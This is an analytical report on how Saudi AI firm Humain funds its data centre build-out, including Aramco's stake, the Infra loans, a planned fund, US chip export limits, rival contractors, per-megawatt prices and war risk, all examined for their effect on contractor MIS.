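On 1 November 2026 the state-controlled oil company Aramco completed its purchase of 49% of Humain. Aramco is putting about SAR 9.9 billion in cash into Humain during 2026, more than the whole MIS contract is worth. Humain can probably afford to pay MIS, then, although the cash may also have to pay for chips, grid connections and several other builders. Humain also planned a separate $2.5 billion fund for the 250 megawatts of capacity that MIS is building, but the fund does not appear to have opened to investors by early December.

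### Where the money has come from

| Source of money | Amount | Date | Stage by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AirTrunk partnership | About $3 billion | October 2025 | Announced |
| Loan framework with Infra | Up to $1.2 billion | January 2026 | Non-binding |
| Package for data centres near Riyadh | At least $5.3 billion | May 2026 | Humain had hired an adviser |
| Data centre fund | $2.5 billion | September 2026 | Probably still waiting for approval |
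| Aramco's 49% stake | $2.6 billion in cash | November 2026 | Completed |
| Two loans from Infra | Up to $667 million | November 2026 | Signed |
| Stock market listing | Unknown | By 2029 | In preparation |

Adding these amounts together would count some money twice, because the two Infra loans are part of the January framework. Other entries may overlap too.

Aramco's $2.6 billion in cash is the most certain of the large sums going to Humain. Aramco is also contributing AI, computing and digital assets, and PIF keeps 51% of Humain, according to the joint press release published by Abdel Azim (2026) in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*. The deal took a year. PIF and Aramco had signed a non-binding outline in October 2025, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *أرامكو" تكمل الاستحواذ على 49% من "هيوماين" بضخ 9.9 مليار ريال*.

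Infra, the state's National Infrastructure Fund, signed its two loans a week after the Aramco deal closed. Akhbaar24's *صندوق البنية التحتية يموّل "هيوماين" بـ2.5 مليار ريال* put their total at SAR 2.5 billion. Up to SAR 1.1 billion is for chips to fill about 25 megawatts of data centre capacity, and up to SAR 1.4 billion is for substations, power lines and grid connections that could eventually serve 1 gigawatt, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), an article for investors. Humain and Infra have not disclosed the interest rates or how much Humain has drawn.

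Neither loan is for the kind of building work MIS does. The power loan could still help MIS if a missing grid connection is what has delayed Humain's order for the last 50 megawatts.

Humain has been slower to raise foreign money. In September 2025 it was in early talks with the American investment firms Blackstone and BlackRock, according to *PIF’s Humain explores global funding to expand AI data centers* (Ismail, 2025). Six weeks later it announced a partnership with AirTrunk, a data centre company owned by Blackstone and a Canadian pension fund. Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Riyadh’s Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025) reported an initial investment of about $3 billion. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said BlackRock might eventually join.

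For another part of its financing, Humain had hired the bank Goldman Sachs to advise it on raising at least 20 billion riyals. The headline of a summary on the website Rallies, *Humain Secures 20 Billion Riyals Financing for 2GW Riyadh Data Centers*, overstates this, because hiring an adviser does not secure financing.

The Saudi state owns most of Aramco and all of PIF, and Infra is a state lender, so nearly all the money Humain had definitely secured by December came from the state. Aramco's investment spreads the cost beyond PIF, but it is weak evidence that private investors want to own Saudi data centres, and the fund would be a better test of that.

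### The fund for the 250 megawatts

Amin announced the fund at the start of September 2026 without giving its size. Bloomberg's sources then said Humain wanted to raise an initial $2.5 billion in debt and equity from Saudi and foreign investors. Al-Eqtisadiah's *هيوماين" السعودية تستهدف صندوقاً بـ2.5 مليار دولار لبناء مراكز بيانات*, which carried Bloomberg's story in Arabic, named the manager as BSF Capital, the investment bank that also runs MIS's data centre fund.

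BSF Capital needed approval from the Capital Market Authority before it could approach investors, which it expected to take two or three months. That put approval between early November and early December at the earliest, and investors would then need time to study the offer. Neither Humain nor BSF Capital appears to have announced approval or a closing, so the offer is at most slightly late.

The sources did not describe what investors would own. The most likely model is BSF Capital's fund with MIS, in which investors hold units and the fund owns the buildings. If the new fund works the same way, Humain will sell it the buildings or let it pay to build them, and then rent them back or find other tenants. Lenders would receive interest and repayments out of the rent, and unit holders would receive the rest.

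A rough calculation shows how much would depend on finding tenants. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal estimates that if developers deliver about half of the announced capacity, Saudi Arabia will need up to $42 billion for AI and cloud projects by 2030, including $32 billion of debt, according to Hancock. With the same proportions, a $2.5 billion fund would borrow about $1.9 billion and raise $0.6 billion from unit holders. The calculation assumes that lenders charge 7% and unit holders want 12%.

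| | Amount | Annual return | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | $1.9 billion | 7% | $133 million |
| Equity | $0.6 billion | 12% | $72 million |
| Total | $2.5 billion | | $205 million |

The fund would need rent of about $820,000 per megawatt each year, on top of running costs and loan repayments. At that rent, it would need tenants for at least about two-thirds of the 250 megawatts just to cover its interest. Investors will probably want Humain to sign a long lease for the whole capacity. They would then rely on Humain's ability to pay, which Aramco's stake should have improved.

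The $2.5 billion is slightly more than the $2.34 billion price of the MIS contract, so it appears to cover only the buildings. Infra's chip loan comes to $11.7 million per megawatt. At that rate, chips for 250 megawatts would cost another $2.9 billion, and probably more, since a loan often covers only part of a purchase. Humain would have to raise that money elsewhere or rent to customers who bring their own chips.

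Bloomberg's sources also said the project could eventually grow to 1 gigawatt. At the price MIS charges for its latest 200 megawatts, another 750 megawatts would be worth about SAR 26 billion including VAT, or 20 times MIS's 2025 revenue. MIS has no contract for any of this extra capacity. Humain would first have to raise several times as much money, and it could give the work to other builders.

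### PIF's spending curbs and the plan for a listing

PIF is richer than its spending curbs might suggest. In August 2025 it disclosed an $8 billion writedown on its "giga-projects", the enormous construction schemes of Vision 2030. The writedown reduced their share of its assets from 8% to 6% (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi’s Humain is planning an IPO and a $2.5 billion fund*). But $8 billion is less than 1% of the $900 billion PIF now holds. The writedown also took no cash out of the fund, because it recorded a fall in the value of things PIF had already paid for.

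Still, the losses give PIF a reason to be more careful with the next expensive programme. It has scaled back the giga-projects and told the companies it owns to cut capital spending. AI has done comparatively well, since Humain is one of the main companies in PIF's 2026–2030 strategy, according to EnterpriseAM.

Humain's plans are very large, even for PIF. In September Humain was aiming for 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, and the November press release gave 3 gigawatts. Part of the increase may come from Aramco's assets or from a different way of measuring capacity. At MIS's average price, the buildings for 3 gigawatts would cost about $28 billion. Chips, priced at the rate of Infra's loan, would add $35 billion. Aramco's cash for 2026 covers about 4% of the combined cost.

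Amin wants to list Humain on the Riyadh and New York stock exchanges by 2029, and in September he was recruiting people to prepare for it. Kurt Davis Jr of Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that a listing would bring permanent capital and audited accounts, which should make it cheaper for Humain to borrow. But he added that in 2029 Humain would still have most of its spending ahead. Shareholders would be buying a company that was still building its data centres and had little rental income to show whether its plan works.

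Humain's listing will come too late to fund MIS's current contract, which MIS could finish in spring 2028 if Humain orders the last part soon, but it could fund later contracts. The listing might also hurt MIS's share price. Some investors may have bought MIS because the exchange had no other Saudi AI companies, and they could then buy Humain instead.

The timing also depends on the war. In June 2026 the Saudi builder Mutlaq Al Ghowairi Contracting postponed an offering that could have raised up to $800 million, and Hancock reports that other companies have withdrawn listings because they expected weak demand. Lenders have been less nervous about the state itself, placing about $16.5 billion of orders for the $3.25 billion of international Islamic bonds that Saudi Arabia issued around the start of September, its first foreign borrowing since the war began.

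### American chips and the choice of investors

The United States controls exports of advanced AI chips to Saudi Arabia, so Humain cannot freely buy them for its data centres. In November 2025, the US approved sales to Humain of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell-generation GB300 chips, according to the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, received the same allowance. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that both companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

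The 35,000 approved chips would use less than half of the data centre capacity MIS is building, according to a rough estimate based on Humain's October plan with Nvidia. The plan starts with 14 megawatts for about 6,000 Blackwell chips, followed by 70 megawatts for about 21,000 chips of the newer Vera Rubin generation, EconoTimes reported. The approved chips would use about 80 megawatts at the Blackwell ratio, or nearly 110 at the average for the whole plan.

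The October plan alone could use up the allowance, if the chips for Humain's American customer count towards it, which they may not. The approval counts chips in GB300-equivalents, and Vera Rubin chips are more powerful than GB300s. If the first 6,000 chips count one for one, 29,000 GB300-equivalents remain for the other 21,000. The plan would then exceed the limit if the US counted each Vera Rubin chip as more than about 1.4 GB300s.

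Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* reported that, in the same month as the approval, Humain and Nvidia announced plans to deploy up to 600,000 chips within three years. Some will go to data centres in the United States and need no export licence, but for the rest Humain will need much more than the November approval. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the sale as a central part of the Trump administration's "Compute Diplomacy", so future approvals will probably depend on relations between the two governments as well as on Humain's security.

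US export rules affect whom Humain wants as an investor. The US has moved the Emirates into a more trusted export category, A:5, which lets G42 buy advanced chips without a licence until 2027. G42 has held preliminary talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, partly to keep that access for longer. Saudi Arabia did not have A:5 status in September 2026. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory firm McLarty Associates told Hancock that Humain was seeking outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement with Washington.

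If so, the Aramco deal did little for that aim. Two Saudi owners now hold all of Humain, so an American investor could get a large stake only if one of them sold shares or Humain issued new ones. American investors could more easily put money into individual data centres, through AirTrunk or the new fund. A New York listing would be another route.

The export rules could also cause trouble for MIS's hosting business. MIS planned to host Humain's first cluster in the Saudi Fransi Capital fund's data centres, and one of the fund's other tenants is the Saudi arm of SenseTime, a Chinese company that the US put on a trade blacklist in 2019. The fund has several centres, so the two tenants may well be in different buildings, and there is no public sign that the US has objected. But American inspectors would have good reason to ask who else can enter a building that holds restricted chips.

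### The other builders

MIS relies on Humain much more than Humain relies on MIS. By December, Humain had at least four other large building projects, most of them with partners that share the cost.

Humain's joint venture with the telecoms company STC is the closest in size to the MIS contract. Humain owns 51% and STC 49%, and they plan to start with 250 megawatts and grow to 1 gigawatt, "subject to customer demand", according to Arab News. The match with MIS's 250 megawatts seems to be a coincidence, because STC and Humain agreed on their figure in December 2025, when MIS had won only 50 megawatts.

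The venture has begun with a much smaller building in Riyadh. Hassan Allam Construction of Egypt and Sterling & Wilson of India won an estimated SAR 750 million ($200 million) contract for the first phase, according to MEED's *Joint venture wins Riyadh data centre construction deal* (2026). The finished site will have one ordinary hall of 5 megawatts and four halls of 11.2 megawatts each for densely packed AI chips. The first phase provides 16.2 megawatts, which matches the combined capacity of the ordinary hall and one AI hall.

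The two contractors have 16 months for that phase. MIS also has 16 months for each of three blocks, probably of 50 megawatts each, and must build them at nearly the same time. MIS may be repeating one design and ordering equipment in bulk, and the joint venture may have no reason to hurry before it has tenants. Even so, the comparison suggests that Humain has given MIS a tight schedule.

MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported on 1 September that Humain and the developer DataVolt had begun work on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea. AirTrunk is to help finance, develop and operate other centres. Humain also plans up to 1 gigawatt of capacity by 2030 in a venture with the American technology companies AMD and Cisco.

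Humain invited bids in October for the Al-Saad data centre in Riyadh, which will have 100 megawatts of capacity and an option for another 100, MEED reported. The contract covers engineering, procurement and construction, much the same work as MIS does, so MIS would need to win jobs like it to keep growing. Humain picked a contractor in September for the infrastructure of its 6-gigawatt campus, and that contractor is still in early planning.

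MIS's 250 megawatts are about two-thirds of the capacity for which Humain already has a builder, if the total includes the 100 megawatts at Oxagon and the 16.2 in Riyadh. They are only 8% of Humain's target of 3 gigawatts. MIS's chief executive wants a fifth of the market for building data centres, which would be 600 megawatts of that target. To reach that, MIS would have to beat international contractors for new work, or persuade partners such as STC and AirTrunk to hire it.

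### Prices per megawatt

| Project | Capacity | Price | Price per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIS for Humain, without VAT | 250 MW | $2.03 billion | $8.1 million |
| MIS for Humain, with VAT | 250 MW | $2.34 billion | $9.4 million |
| Al-Saad, Riyadh (estimate) | 100 MW | $1 billion | $10 million |
| MIS for the Saudi Fransi Capital fund | 72 MW | $0.8 billion | $11.1 million |
| Humain and STC, first phase (estimate) | 16.2 MW | $200 million | $12.3 million |

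MIS's work for Humain has the lowest price per megawatt in the table, and the price rises as the projects get smaller. Size probably explains much of the difference. The first phase of a site often has to include roads, offices and power equipment that later phases will share, so the table doesn't show that Hassan Allam and Sterling & Wilson charge 30% more than MIS for the same work.

The megawatt figures may not measure the same thing either. The 16.2 megawatts in the STC venture are "IT load", the power that reaches the computers. A site's power usage effectiveness is the total power it draws, including for cooling, divided by its IT load. Infra asks borrowers to aim for 1.4 or lower, according to Nexithon Technologies.

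It is unclear whether MIS's 250 megawatts are IT load or total power. If they are total power, a ratio of 1.4 would leave about 179 megawatts for the computers:

250 MW ÷ 1.4 = 179 MW

$2.34 billion ÷ 179 MW = $13.1 million per MW

That would make MIS the most expensive builder in the table, or the second most expensive, at $11.4 million, without VAT. It isn't clear from the published prices which ranking is right.

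The contracts may differ in scope, which adds more uncertainty. MIS is responsible for both design and construction, as the winner at Al-Saad will be. MEED describes the Hassan Allam and Sterling & Wilson contract as covering civil, architectural, mechanical, electrical, plumbing and infrastructure work, but doesn't mention design. The contracts may also include different equipment, since some clients buy generators and cooling plant directly to secure early delivery.

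All the prices fall between $8 million and $13 million per megawatt, a fairly narrow range given these differences. They give no clear sign that Humain is overpaying MIS or that MIS has bid recklessly low. The winning bid at Al-Saad should be more informative, since the work is similar and the contractors have to compete for it.

### The war with Iran

After the drone strikes on its Gulf data centres in March 2026, Amazon's cloud business had to move customers' work to other regions and expected repairs to take a long time. According to Hancock, these were the first military attacks to directly target and disrupt a large American technology company's data centres. Companies choosing a site in the Gulf used to think mainly about power, cost and export rules, but now they also have to consider the risk of an attack on the data centre.

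The war has had little visible effect on Humain's building plans. MIS signed its first building contract in the same month as the strikes, and Humain enlarged the project fivefold in August. It has also started work at Oxagon, invited bids for Al-Saad and placed orders with MIS for SAR 5.2 billion of the extra work, including VAT.

Geography helps Saudi Arabia somewhat. The fighting has blocked most of Qatar's gas exports through the Strait of Hormuz, but Saudi Arabia also has ports on the Red Sea, so builders can probably still bring in heavy equipment. Oxagon is on that coast, far from Iran, though Riyadh, where Humain is building or planning several centres, is closer.

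Insurance could become a larger problem than construction. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war damage, so an owner needs separate cover, and lenders often insist on it. For every 1% of the buildings' value that insurers charge each year, war cover on the MIS project would cost $23 million, or 11% of the $205 million of rent in the calculation above. Insuring the chips, which may be worth more than the buildings, would cost extra. Humain could absorb the cost or ask the state to carry the risk. If it passed the cost on to tenants, it would lose part of the price advantage it hopes to get from cheap power.

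A customer can also protect itself by keeping copies of its data and spare computing capacity in another country. This works well for ordinary cloud services, as Amazon's transfers showed, but is more expensive for AI because the chips are costly and often scarce. The war probably reduces demand most among foreign companies that could rent elsewhere. Saudi ministries and banks have less choice because data protection rules encourage or require them to keep some data in the kingdom.

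### Who has agreed to use the capacity

| Customer | Capacity | Timing | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | About 500 MW | Not given | Named as first customer in November 2025 |
| Unnamed US company | 50 MW | June 2027 | Subject to final agreements |
| Nebius | Up to 50 MW | From late 2027 | Preliminary agreement |
| Humain's own cloud | 20 MW | July or August 2027 | Subject to final agreements |

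The three outside customers would take up to 600 megawatts, a fifth of Humain's target for 2030. Most of that is for one project for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE’s G42* listed the project among the deals Humain announced in late 2025. A project of that size would need far more chips than the US approved for Humain at the time, so Humain would need further approval unless xAI obtained its own export licences.

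Nebius, which rents out AI computing, would take half of the first 100 megawatts at Oxagon, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*. The unnamed American customer is part of the October plan with Nvidia, which Humain announced seven months after the strikes on Amazon's centres. At least one American company was therefore still willing to consider the Gulf, but neither deal was final when it became public.

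Humain's other listed partners are mainly suppliers. AMD and Qualcomm, for example, want to sell it chips, and their plans add to the capacity Humain has to fill.

Humain can fill some of the space itself. It trains and runs ALLaM, its Arabic language model, and in September it launched a cloud service on Nvidia chips, which Middle East AI News described as a small part of its plans with Nvidia. Aramco expects to use Humain's computing for its oil and gas operations, which would give Humain revenue from a large company with a real use for the service. Aramco also has a framework agreement to rent data centre space from MIS, but it could order less from MIS if it moves its computing to Humain, which it now half owns.

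Humain also plans to win customers by investing in them. Amin hopes to launch a venture capital fund of at least $10 billion by the end of 2026. It will invest only in companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or to employ people in the kingdom. This should bring in tenants, but some will pay rent with Humain's own money, and their leases will be worth little if the start-ups fail.

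Infra's published lending rules require a developer to have contracts, or negotiations at an advanced stage, for at least half of a data centre's capacity before Infra completes a loan, according to Nexithon Technologies. Applied to MIS's 250 megawatts, that rule would require contracts or advanced negotiations for at least 125 megawatts.

Humain has not publicly tied any customer to those buildings. The American company is a possible tenant for the first block, because it wants 50 megawatts in June 2027 and MIS should finish 50 around March, which would leave about three months to install the chips. There is no obvious candidate for the other 200 megawatts. Humain owes MIS the same amount for the work it has ordered whether or not it finds tenants, and a state-backed client can afford to build ahead of demand for a while. But if the first buildings stay empty, Humain can delay the fifth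 work order or decline to extend the project towards 1 gigawatt.
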